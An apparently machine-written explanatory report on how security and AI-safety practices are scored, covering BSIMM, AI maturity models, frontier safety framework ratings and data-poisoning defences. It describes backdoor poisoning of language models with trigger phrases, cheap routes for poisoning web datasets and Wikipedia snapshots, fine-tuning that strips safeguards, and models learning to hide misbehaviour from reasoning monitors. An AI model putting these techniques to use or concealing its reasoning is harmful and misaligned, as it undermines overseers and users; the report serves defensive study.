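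BSIMM partly addresses this criticism by splitting a practice into steps. In the second edition, a company earned credit for choosing where its release gates would go and collecting the information they would need, even if it let every product through. McGraw and colleagues thought this a sensible first step, because enforcing a gate too early can halt production. Enforcing the gates was a separate activity, and in 2016 it was one of nine activities that McGraw found at the top 11 companies and at none of the bottom 11. But no list can be split finely enough to separate a careful code review from a hasty one, so at some point an assessor has to judge how well the work was done.

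Assessors don't always agree, and the best data on this comes from SPICE, a 1990s international project to create a standard for assessing software processes. *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, by El Emam, Briand and Smith, studies a 1996 assessment at a British aircraft manufacturer. Two assessors, one from the company and one from outside, sat in the same interviews and then separately rated each practice as not, partially, largely or fully adequate.

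The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which removes the agreement expected from chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two assessors each approve 80% of practices at random, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree 80% of the time, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38, so their agreement is much weaker than the 80% figure suggests.

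Six of the 15 processes that the pairs rated fell below the study's minimum standard for agreement. In three of the six, the cause was a systematic bias by one assessor, so more interviews would not have helped. This was one assessment at one company, and a later trial of a revised draft of the standard found high agreement. *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (El Emam, 1998) pooled 70 pairs of ratings from seven European organisations and found that agreement varied widely, even when the assessors and the method stayed the same.

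These studies probably overstate how consistent assessments are. Both assessors heard the same answers, so the figures measure only how closely they agreed in interpreting the evidence. Two teams that interviewed different people on different days would have more reasons to disagree.

The SPICE figures don't transfer directly to BSIMM. A yes/no mark leaves less room for disagreement than four grades do, and BSIMM's assessors calibrate their decisions against one another's. But a yes/no mark also turns every borderline case into a full point, and it is hard to keep many assessors consistent. In their report on the eighth edition, McGraw, Migues and West thanked more than 90 people for helping to gather the data.

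Reliability matters most when BSIMM is used to compare a company with its own past, which is one of its more defensible uses. Black Duck lists year-on-year progress among the survey's benefits, and the comparison avoids many confounders because the company usually stays in the same industry. But if two assessors would differ on just three activities, a rise from 41 to 44 might mean only that a different person did the second assessment. The list of activities also changes, from 110 in the second edition to 112 in the sixth and 128 recently, so a fair comparison has to use the activities common to both years. Even a real rise shows only that the security programme has grown.

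### Who keeps the benchmark

Forsgren and colleagues observed that vendors favour capabilities that match their products, and consultants favour those that match their assessment tools. BSIMM fits this description: Black Duck sells the assessments, and McGraw was chief technology officer of Cigital, a software security consultancy, when he announced the indisputable facts.

The commercial interest is clearest in Synopsys's advice to managers on using the results. It suggested that they seek a larger budget by showing their superiors "irrefutable evidence" that their company was falling behind similar organisations, or that its peers were better at protecting data. A BSIMM scorecard can show that peers do more of the listed activities, but not that they protect data better.

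The critics had interests as well. Bach was building an alternative process model at Borland, and he cited as an ally Capers Jones, whose own model competed with the CMM. Forsgren and colleagues began their research with Puppet, a software company that was promoting the way of working they studied. It's hard to see who besides interested companies would pay for hundreds of interviews or thousands of survey responses. Commercial interest is a good reason to distrust how a publisher describes its work, but an even better reason to ask for its data. BSIMM does fairly well at providing totals but badly at providing data on individual companies, whose records are confidential.

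### Without the levels and the total

If a publisher dropped the levels and totals and printed only a list of marks for each company, the objections to a fixed ladder would disappear, because there would be no levels to climb in order. The problems with averages and numbering would disappear too, though readers would still need to know which practices guard separate routes and which are layers protecting the same route.

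The objections about popularity, presence and judgement would remain, because they apply to any score built from practices. That would include a score for Forsgren and colleagues' 24 capabilities if companies began reporting it to customers. Adding outcomes to the score would help with all three, because a breach counts whether or not the company's code review was popular, thorough or generously scored.

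Gaming and commercial interest affect outcome measures too. Microsoft's count of security bulletins fell partly because the company began to bundle fixes into monthly batches, and Microsoft itself published the comparisons. A company can reduce the temptation to game its results by keeping them private, as most BSIMM participants can, but then its customers learn nothing from them.

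## How are practices at AI teams and developers scored now?

BSIMM's publisher keeps each company's results private. The newest scorecards for AI developers are online and list every company's marks by name, but their publishers have to judge mostly from what the companies have written about themselves.

Earlier efforts looked at teams. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) gave engineers at Google 28 tests for machine-learning systems and a way to score themselves. Serban, van der Blom and colleagues surveyed 313 practitioners about 29 practices their teams might follow (*Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning*, 2020). Security bodies then adapted the maturity model to AI. OWASP released an AI Maturity Assessment in August 2025, and the Cloud Security Alliance released its *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* in May 2026.

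Two non-profit organisations rate the developers of the most capable models. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on their safety work as a whole.

| Instrument | Who is assessed | Evidence | Outcomes |
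|---|---|---|---|
| ML Test Score | Teams that run a machine-learning system | The team's own tests and records | Not scored |
| 2020 practice survey | Teams, through individual members | Answers to a questionnaire | Only effects that respondents perceived |
| OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment | Organisations that build or use AI | Questionnaire or audit | Not scored |
| Cloud Security Alliance's model | Security programmes of companies that use AI | Self-assessment, or logs and records shown to an assessor | Not scored |
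| SaferAI's framework scores | 12 AI developers | Published safety frameworks | Not scored |
| AI Safety Index | Nine AI developers | Public documents, news reports and a company survey | Partly, through benchmark results and reported incidents |

### Machine-learning teams

Breck and colleagues argued that testing the code is not enough, because nobody writes down a trained model's behaviour in advance. They compared training to compiling, which turns a programmer's source code into a program that a computer can run. In machine learning the source is both the code and the training data, so a team should test its data as it tests its code.

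The 28 tests cover data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring, with seven in each group. In one data test, a team writes down what it expects of its inputs, such as that adults are between one and ten feet tall, so that software can flag records that break the rule. In one model test, the team checks that the number its training optimises moves together with the result it wants. For example, it can show a deliberately worsened model to a few users and see whether their satisfaction falls as expected. Rewards in reinforcement learning are risky for the same reason, since a score can differ from the thing it stands for. Another test requires an automatic system to approve or veto each new model before it reaches users.

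A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the results, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. It then adds up its points in each of the four groups of tests, and its final score is the lowest of the four sums, according to *What is your ML Test Score?*, a tutorial on the rubric. A team with 6 points for data, 5 for model development, 5 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring scores 1 out of 7, although its average is 4.25, because high scores in some groups cannot make up for a low one in another. But teams earn points for running a test whatever the result, so a team whose model keeps failing an automatic test gets the same mark as one whose model passes.

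Breck and colleagues interviewed the people who maintained 36 systems. Across several dozen teams at Google, no single test had been implemented by more than 80% of teams, but at least half had started on most of the tests. They took this as a sign that teams find the tests worth doing. This is an argument from popularity, like those made about BSIMM. They did not compare the scores with how often the systems later failed.

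The rubric also suits a particular kind of system, such as one that predicts which ads people will click and retrains constantly on fresh data. One infrastructure test checks that training twice on the same data produces identical models. Breck and colleagues acknowledged that deep learning often fails this test, and a developer whose training run takes months on tens of thousands of chips is unlikely to repeat it to earn a point.

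Serban and colleagues looked beyond a single company. They found little academic work on good practice in machine learning, so they also drew on blog posts, white papers and slides, and added six practices from ordinary software engineering. Of the 29 practices, 11 concern training and five concern data.

Among machine-learning teams in 2020, the most widely adopted practice was capturing the training objective in a metric that is easy to measure and understand. Sharing that objective within the team came second, and keeping versions of data, models, settings and training scripts came third. Practices closer to security ranked much lower. Peer review of training scripts was 20th, sanity checks on data from outside sources were 22nd, and static analysis was 24th. By comparison, 106 of the 121 companies in BSIMM15, a very different sample, used automated code review tools. The machine-learning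 teams seem to have been better at measuring their models than at checking the data and code used to train them.

Larger teams tended to adopt more practices, as BSIMM companies with more security specialists do. Unlike BSIMM, Serban and colleagues also looked for links between practices and effects. Their statistical models accurately predicted how respondents rated their team's agility, software quality and traceability (the ability to trace a model back to the data and code that produced it). The researchers also compared how much each practice contributed to an effect with how many teams followed it, to identify practices that seemed important but were rare.

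There are two reasons to discount these links. The same people reported both the practices and the effects, which is also the weakness of the DORA surveys. The researchers also took some of the effects from the same documents as the practices. If a document gave only a goal, such as being able to trace a model back to its data, they counted it as an effect, but they counted steps, such as keeping versions of everything, as practices. A team that keeps versions of its data, scripts and models can trace its models almost by definition, so a link between the two is little evidence that the practice works.

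### Maturity models for AI security

OWASP built its AI Maturity Assessment on SAMM to fill SAMM's gaps on AI. According to the security company Tripwire, the assessment has eight domains, each with three levels that run from ad hoc awareness to fully integrated, constantly improving processes. Five of the domains are SAMM's business functions, and the other three are responsible AI, privacy, and data management, which covers "data quality, integrity, and accountability". An organisation can fill in a light questionnaire or have its evidence audited. Tripwire warns that tools for testing bias or resistance to attack are less mature than ordinary security tools, so an assessment may remain theoretical.

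The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security guidance, rates companies in twelve categories on five levels modelled on those of the CMM. A company at level 1 has no capabilities specific to AI, so there is nothing to measure. From level 2 upwards, each category has one to three objectives per level, for a total of 48 to 144 across all twelve. The data security category includes "training data governance" and "data poisoning detection".

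The alliance wrote the maturity model for companies that adopt AI, although those items look promising for a training pipeline. The maturity model sorts companies by whether they run an AI model on their own machines, reach one through a cloud provider's platform, or buy it as a service. Its categories cover the computers used for training, but none covers what a reinforcement learning run rewards. The alliance also says that the maturity model rates a company's security programme and cannot establish whether a particular AI project is secure.

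An assessor can ask for logs, configurations and registers, although the alliance suggests beginning with a 30-minute self-assessment. For each objective, the alliance gives a one-sentence reason why a company that meets it probably has the wider abilities of that level. Those reasons rest on expert judgement for now, but someone could test them with enough scores. Mogull (2026) reports in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* that reviewers sent more than 600 comments on the overall structure and that the objectives had not yet had a public review. Companies may replace an objective with their own equivalent, which helps each company but makes companies harder to compare.

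Neither Tripwire nor the alliance gives any adoption data, such as how many organisations have completed an assessment or how they scored. The alliance says most organisations are weakest on the data side of AI, but gives no figures. It is well placed to collect them, because hundreds of organisations have used its older model for cloud security. It also has a commercial interest in the new model, which is the basis of an expanded membership programme that Mogull advertises in the same article.

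### Twelve safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and 12 of them did. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four dimensions of equal weight:

- **Risk identification:** how the company finds out what could go wrong.
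- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it accepts, and which test results would show that a model exceeds it.
- **Risk treatment:** the safeguards it will apply.
- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions and who checks them.

The researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0% to 100%, 780 scores in all, and published each score with quotations and reasons. Firm promises scored higher than vague ones. For example, between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and several of its scores fell. Such wording matters more now that rules in the EU and California refer to the frameworks.

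| Dimension | Median | Highest company | Best mark on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

OpenAI came just behind Anthropic with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% for committing to look for risks that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

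Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored companies' documents, not their conduct. A company with careful practices can therefore score badly if its document is thin, while detailed promises earn high marks even if the company breaks them. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The amount a company writes also affects its marks. Amazon scored highest on protecting models from theft, at 74%, after filling nearly three pages with details such as the encryption standards it uses. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored 0%. Amazon may well have better security, but the marks don't measure that.

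They also scored only whether a commitment was present, regardless of its quality. A company can earn a high mark for defining the level of dangerous ability at which it will act, even if that level is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

One researcher first scored three of the dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more reviewed all the marks, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This process makes the marks consistent but doesn't estimate how closely two independent scorers would agree, which the SPICE researchers calculated for software assessments. However, anyone can look up the reasons for a mark and dispute them, which outsiders cannot do with BSIMM. The team also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

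The scores for Anthropic are out of date because they cover the May 2025 version of its framework. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version with one that no longer contains a promise to pause development unilaterally, and explained its reasons at length.

The two criteria closest to the training run make up only 4.5% of the overall score when their weights are multiplied out. One covers a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, and the other covers how often the company repeats its tests, including as it uses more computing power for training. None of the 65 criteria covers how a company selects and filters its data or chooses its rewards, so a developer could change both completely without affecting its score.

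### The 54% ceiling

The last column of the table is what Stelling and colleagues call the "peer ceiling". They calculated it by taking the highest mark any company received on each criterion and combining these marks using the normal weights. For example, oversight, one part of the governance dimension, has two equally weighted criteria, so its peer ceiling gives equal weight to the highest mark on each. One criterion is whether a board committee oversees risk decisions, and the other is whether some body outside the board does so.

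| | Board committee | Body outside the board | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Best mark on each | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |

No company scored above 50% for oversight, but a company that combined OpenAI's board committee with Anthropic's outside trust would score 82.5%. A company that combined the highest-scoring practices for every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median.

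A company can use this figure much as it would use a BSIMM scorecard, to find practices that it lacks and at least one similar company has. Black Duck's fictional company learns that it lacks the security checkpoints that most real participants have. A developer that reads SaferAI's results might learn that it lacks an executive in charge of AI risk, while Anthropic has one.

In BSIMM15, 126 of the 128 activities were in use at one or more companies, so a company that adopted everything its peers do would score 98%, against an average of 37%. That score is so high because BSIMM's list largely records what companies already do. SaferAI took its criteria from other industries, and a company that copied the best of all 12 frameworks would still fall 46 points short of the maximum. SaferAI's model is therefore prescriptive, although this combined score describes existing practice.

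One company's example is also enough to set the ceiling, whereas a BSIMM scorecard shows how many companies do something. G42 scored 90% for its management risk committee, Meta 25%, Amazon 10%, and the other nine companies 0%. In BSIMM, a practice this rare would probably sit at level 3, without any suggestion that every company should adopt it.

The most important difference is that BSIMM's assessors use interviews to decide whether a company really carries out an activity, while a high mark from SaferAI shows that a company was willing to put a commitment in writing. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capability. They suggest that companies outside this group may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. If so, 54% overstates what a leading company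 could copy in practice.

Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap between the median and the ceiling could substantially improve safety, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". That assumption resembles the claim that higher BSIMM scores go with fewer breaches, but there is even less evidence for it. The Scorecard studies compared scores with vulnerability counts, whereas Stelling and colleagues had no outcome data.

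### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, includes some outcomes when it grades AI companies. For its summer 2026 grades, it collected evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. The sources were company documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Each reviewer on the panel graded the domains closest to their expertise from A to F and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the domains.

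| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The institute's tables give OpenAI a C, though its text gives a C+ in one place. The C is more consistent with Anthropic's grade, which is a C+ even though its score of 2.66 is closer to the 2.7 of a B-.

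For the safety frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators but had its own panel do the grading. Anthropic leads on both lists, with a B- from the panel and 34% from SaferAI. Changes to the frameworks between the two assessments may explain part of the difference, but more of it probably comes from SaferAI's standard, which is what people expect of a nuclear plant or an airline. The panel gave a D- to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published no framework, partly because they have safety teams. The order of the companies also differs, with SaferAI putting Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind and the panel putting it behind.

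Current harms is the domain that includes outcomes, such as results on four outside safety benchmarks and publicly reported incidents, though it also covers practices such as marking AI-generated images so that others can recognise them. Because the institute grades both frameworks and harms, a reader can roughly check whether better frameworks go with less harm. With letters converted to grade points (B- is 2.7, for example), the correlation between the two grades is about 0.7 across the nine companies. But this depends on the top three companies. Among the other six the correlation is about 0.1, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better on harms than Meta and xAI, which do have frameworks.

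Nine companies are too few for firm conclusions. The grades also came from one panel, so a reviewer's good opinion of a company in one domain may have influenced its grade in the other. The number of reported incidents depends partly on how many people use a product, as vulnerability counts did for Windows. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they blame on chatbots, and a company with far fewer users would probably face fewer such claims even if its product were no safer. Reviewers also cautioned that a good benchmark result amounts to "basic functionality".

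The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor safety work from poor disclosure and has to assume that official reports are true. It asked companies how far they had implemented their own frameworks, which is the closest any of these scorecards comes to measuring conduct. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said the work was in progress. But a framework is easier to implement when its commitments are vague. Stelling and colleagues found that in 2025 Google DeepMind changed its framework from saying that it "will" update its safety arguments after further testing to saying that it "may" do so "if deemed necessary". A company with such a clause can truthfully report that it has implemented the clause even if it never updates its safety arguments.

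Some indicators measure agreement with the institute more than safety. In the information sharing domain, companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could disagree with the statement and still train its models carefully.

Only one of the 37 indicators is about fine-tuning, and it covers whether the developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further after release. No indicator covers how a company filters its training data or checks its rewards.

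The survey comes closer, with questions about training on a model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises reasoning that looks bad, a model may learn to hide such reasoning. The institute asked companies whether they agree that developers should be cautious about this kind of training and should disclose the training methods they apply to reasoning. OpenAI endorsed caution but did not tick the item on disclosure. However, it commented that it had accidentally rewarded some released models based on their written reasoning, had corrected the rewards, and had seen no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI found this after release and traced the cause, but the fault appears in the index only as a survey comment.

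### Visible practices and safety guarantees

These scorecards mostly reward visible activity, such as publishing a framework or hiring outside testers. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that such activity has made developers' safety claims acceptable to the public and regulators, although the methods behind it cannot guarantee that a model is safe.

Spelda and Stritecky begin with two methods that developers usually combine. In the first, people compare a model's answers, and another model learns from their choices to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Spelda and Stritecky argue that this cannot remove every harmful ability because people give incomplete and inconsistent feedback, the reward model can learn the wrong lesson from it, and a model trained on a vast amount of text can do too many things for anyone to cover them all.

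Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, is supposed to find the problems that remain. Spelda and Stritecky compare it with testing ordinary software. A program with 30 independent yes/no decisions has more than a billion possible routes, so testers can try only a sample and must guess how reliable the rest is. A language model can receive far more possible requests than that. A poisoned model may also be built to pass the tests and misbehave later. Good results may not last either, since researchers have broken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on fewer than 100 examples.

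Spelda and Stritecky argue convincingly against guarantees, but a method can reduce harm without offering a guarantee. Nobody can test every route through Windows either, yet Microsoft's software probably still became harder to break into. Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite evidence that filters on a model's inputs and outputs make its safeguards harder to get around. Their argument doesn't settle how much a practice reduces harm, which is the useful question for a scorecard.

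Their claim about persuasion has less support. It rests on the developers' own announcements and on a theory about how security officials manage public fear, which scholars developed from cases such as migration and terrorism. Spelda and Stritecky did not measure whether any regulator or customer trusted a company more because of its red teaming. A scorecard could still have the effect they describe. The top grade in the AI Safety Index was a C+, but the company that earned it can mention its first place in a sales pitch, and few customers will notice the grade.

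They also support a proposal for developers to keep a "reward report" for each system, with up-to-date information on what its reinforcement learning is meant to achieve and what audits have found. Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute has a criterion for such a report.

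## Which security practices carry over to training data?

The way software companies handle third-party components could be a starting point for adding data curation to the scorecards for AI developers, because a developer that trains on web text also depends on the work of strangers.

### From components to documents

A careful software team keeps an inventory of its outside components and checks that each one arrived unaltered. When someone reports a flaw in a component, the team looks up which of its products use that component and installs a fixed version.

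The counterparts for data would be:

- **Source records**, which note where each batch of data came from and when the developer collected it.
- **Integrity checks**, which use a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
- **Dataset documentation**, sometimes called a data card, which describes how someone collected a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for.
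- **A bill of materials**, which lists every dataset that went into a model. One line might give Wikipedia, the date of the snapshot, its hash, and its share of the training mix.

The comparison between software components and training documents fails in two ways. A component has a name and version that anyone can look up in a vulnerability database, but developers have no comparable public list of bad documents. Once a document has influenced a model's weights, there is also no fixed version to install, so the developer may have to train the model again, which can take months.

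A data inventory is most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose someone discovers in June that a group of websites has served poisoned pages since March. A developer with dated source records can tell which of its models trained on those pages, instead of having to suspect every model trained since March. But the inventory doesn't help anyone discover the poisoning.

### What SP 800-218A asks for

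The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework, one of the guidelines that Zahan and colleagues reviewed without finding proof of which practices improve security. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, extended it to AI models. Their document, usually known by its number, SP 800-218A, adds a practice that the software framework lacks: confirming the integrity of data before using it to train, fine-tune or test a model. These are its main requests on data, with the priority that NIST suggests for each:

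| Task | Priority |
|---|---|
| Protect the data from unauthorised access and changes | High |
| Analyse the data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before use | High |
| Verify the integrity, provenance and security of datasets from other organisations | High |
| Track the provenance of data where known, and document which data has no known provenance | Medium |
| Include adversarial samples, inputs designed to fool a model, in training and testing data | Medium |

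Booth and colleagues suggest only that developers "consider" keeping training data for later reference and disclosing where it came from. Yet they note elsewhere that reviewing old training data can help to find the root cause of a vulnerability. They also advise developers to allow for the time and expense of rebuilding a model when planning how to respond to a vulnerability.

The provenance task would be easy to pass. Booth and colleagues accept that developers can't always establish where data came from, so a developer that labels nine-tenths of its data "origin unknown" has done what they ask. Their advice is reasonable because knowing the size of the gap is better than ignoring it, but a yes/no scorecard would give this developer the same mark as one that had traced all its data.

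Analysing data for poisoning has a similar problem. Booth and colleagues list methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, but don't specify how much of the data a developer should examine or how many bad documents a method should catch. They call their document a starting point and not a checklist, and it has no levels or scores, so an assessor would have to supply the standard.

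The document also covers only cybersecurity. Planted text that makes a model misbehave is within its scope, but an accurate virology paper that gives a model dangerous knowledge probably isn't, because no attack has taken place.

SP 800-218A is still current. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned it, but as of April 2026 NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page listed it as final. The page also listed version 1.1 of the parent framework as current, although NIST had planned to finish version 1.2 by the end of March. The draft of version 1.2 adds practices on continuous improvement and reliable software updates, neither of which concerns data.

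NIST is now writing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an overlay for AI developers that would link those controls to the practices in SP 800-218A. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* says the project changed its name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Older documents, including SP 800-218A, kept their wording.

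### The 2025 guidance on data security

The National Security Agency (NSA) guide *AI Data Security* (2025) gives more specific advice. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, and announced it on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*. The guide is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, but much of it applies to anyone who trains a model. It recommends keeping a signed, append-only record of where data came from and every change to it. It also recommends that developers check the database's certificate before a training run and abort the run if the check fails, which makes the check a gate like a build system that rejects vulnerable components.

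The guide is most useful where it matches defences to particular attacks. Some public datasets, such as the image collection LAION-2B, are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the content. If the owner of a listed website lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy it and replace what the dataset's users download. The agencies estimate that buying enough of a dataset to poison it costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and $60 in some.

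Hashes are a good defence against this attack. The curator publishes a hash of each item when adding it to the list, and users discard any download that doesn't match. Lin and colleagues warn that an attacker can compute a new checksum, but here the attacker would also have to change the curator's list. Signing the list protects against that.

Hashes don't help against one attack on Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month. An attacker who knows the schedule can edit pages just before a snapshot, so that it captures the edits before volunteers undo them. The hash of a downloaded snapshot still matches, because the bad text was there when Wikipedia made it. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest capturing pages in random order or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them.

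Text that a developer collects by crawling the web has no trusted original to compare it with and no curator to catch edits. The agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many sites, but this would also discard much that is rare and true. They call filtering at this scale a "best-effort endeavor" and say they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for it.

They also encourage buyers to ask dataset and model providers to certify formally that their data contains nothing known to be compromised. A provider that has never looked for poisoned data could truthfully certify this.

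### The 250-document study

The agencies suggested adding more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model would forget them. Five months later, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research centre) published strong evidence against relying on this.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for matching data to model size, so the smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned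 documents at random into each dataset and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. Here, the model was meant to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues tested for the backdoor by comparing the models' output with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

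The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack's strength depended on this percentage, it should have been far weaker on the largest model.

The attack also worked about equally well when the researchers changed the amount of data and kept the model the same. The result therefore does not seem to depend on larger models learning from fewer examples, which might have cancelled out the effect of the extra clean data. The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

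One limit of the result is that gibberish is a simple and not very dangerous behaviour. Souly and colleagues also planted a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by continuing to train an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share of the data. They don't know whether a more complex behaviour, such as an AI agent leaking files in certain situations, would take more documents. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the fine-tuning that developers do before release. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, so the agencies' advice may have some value when the clean data comes after the poison.

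The largest model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, is also small by current standards. Olmo 3's main run used up to about 23 times as many training tokens. The figure of 250 might hold at that scale, but assuming so means extrapolating over a range as wide as the one between the standard datasets of the study's smallest and largest models. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's collection and filtering.

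### What reading a sample can find

SP 800-218A suggests that people examine some of the data themselves, and a survey could easily turn this into an activity called "samples the data for review". The 250-document result shows why the mark would mean little. If a collection of N documents contains 250 bad ones and a team reads n at random, the chance of seeing at least one is:

chance = 1 − (1 − 250 ÷ N)ⁿ

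If each team reads 10,000 documents at one minute each, each team's reading would take one person about a month of full-time work. The last row is based on an assumed average of 1,000 tokens per document, which puts the training data of the largest model in the study at about 260 million documents.

| Documents in the collection | Chance of seeing a bad one in 10,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
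|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 22% | about 120,000 |
| 100 million | 2.5% | about 1.2 million |
| 260 million | 1% | about 3.1 million |

A survey would give all three teams the same mark for the same effort, although the first is about 20 times as likely as the third to find a poisoned document. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the team with 100 million documents would need one person to read for about ten years. Partial credit like SAMM's wouldn't distinguish the teams either, because it depends on how many applications a practice covers, not on the share of the data that someone reads.

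These chances are also too high because they assume that a reader who sees a bad document will recognize it. A reader might notice a page that turns into gibberish, though the web has plenty of harmless junk. A carefully written poisoned page would look normal. The agencies make a similar point about Wikipedia edits that look valid to reviewers but affect how a machine learns.

Sampling is still useful for common problems. If 1% of a collection is spam, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 examples, enough to show that the filters need work. Sampling fails against an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents.

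Automatic filters can scan every document, so the useful measure is the share of bad documents they catch. If about 250 poisoned documents must get through for an attack to work, a filter that catches 90% forces the attacker to plant about 2,500. That makes the attack much harder if each document is difficult to place, but only slightly harder if a script can publish them. A developer could measure the catch rate by asking outsiders to hide harmless test documents in a copy of the data and counting how many its filters find. A scorecard that recorded this rate would show how well the filters work, not only that the developer has them.

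### Filtering out hazardous topics

The best evidence that a data practice changes the resulting model concerns dangerous knowledge, not poisoning. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after pretraining, but a few hundred steps of further training are typically enough to undo such safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that had never learned the dangerous material would better resist this further training.

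Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered data and some on filtered data. The filter first searched each document for terms associated with biological weapons research, such as "pathogen", and passed any document with fewer than two of them. In the more selective version, a small AI classifier then judged the other documents and removed those it rated as hazardous.

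The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught, about 8.4% of those in the main pretraining phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weaker filter used the classifier only in the final phase and removed about 5% of documents there. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public multiple-choice benchmark of biology questions that stand in for weapons-related knowledge, then attacked the models by training them on text about biological threats. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

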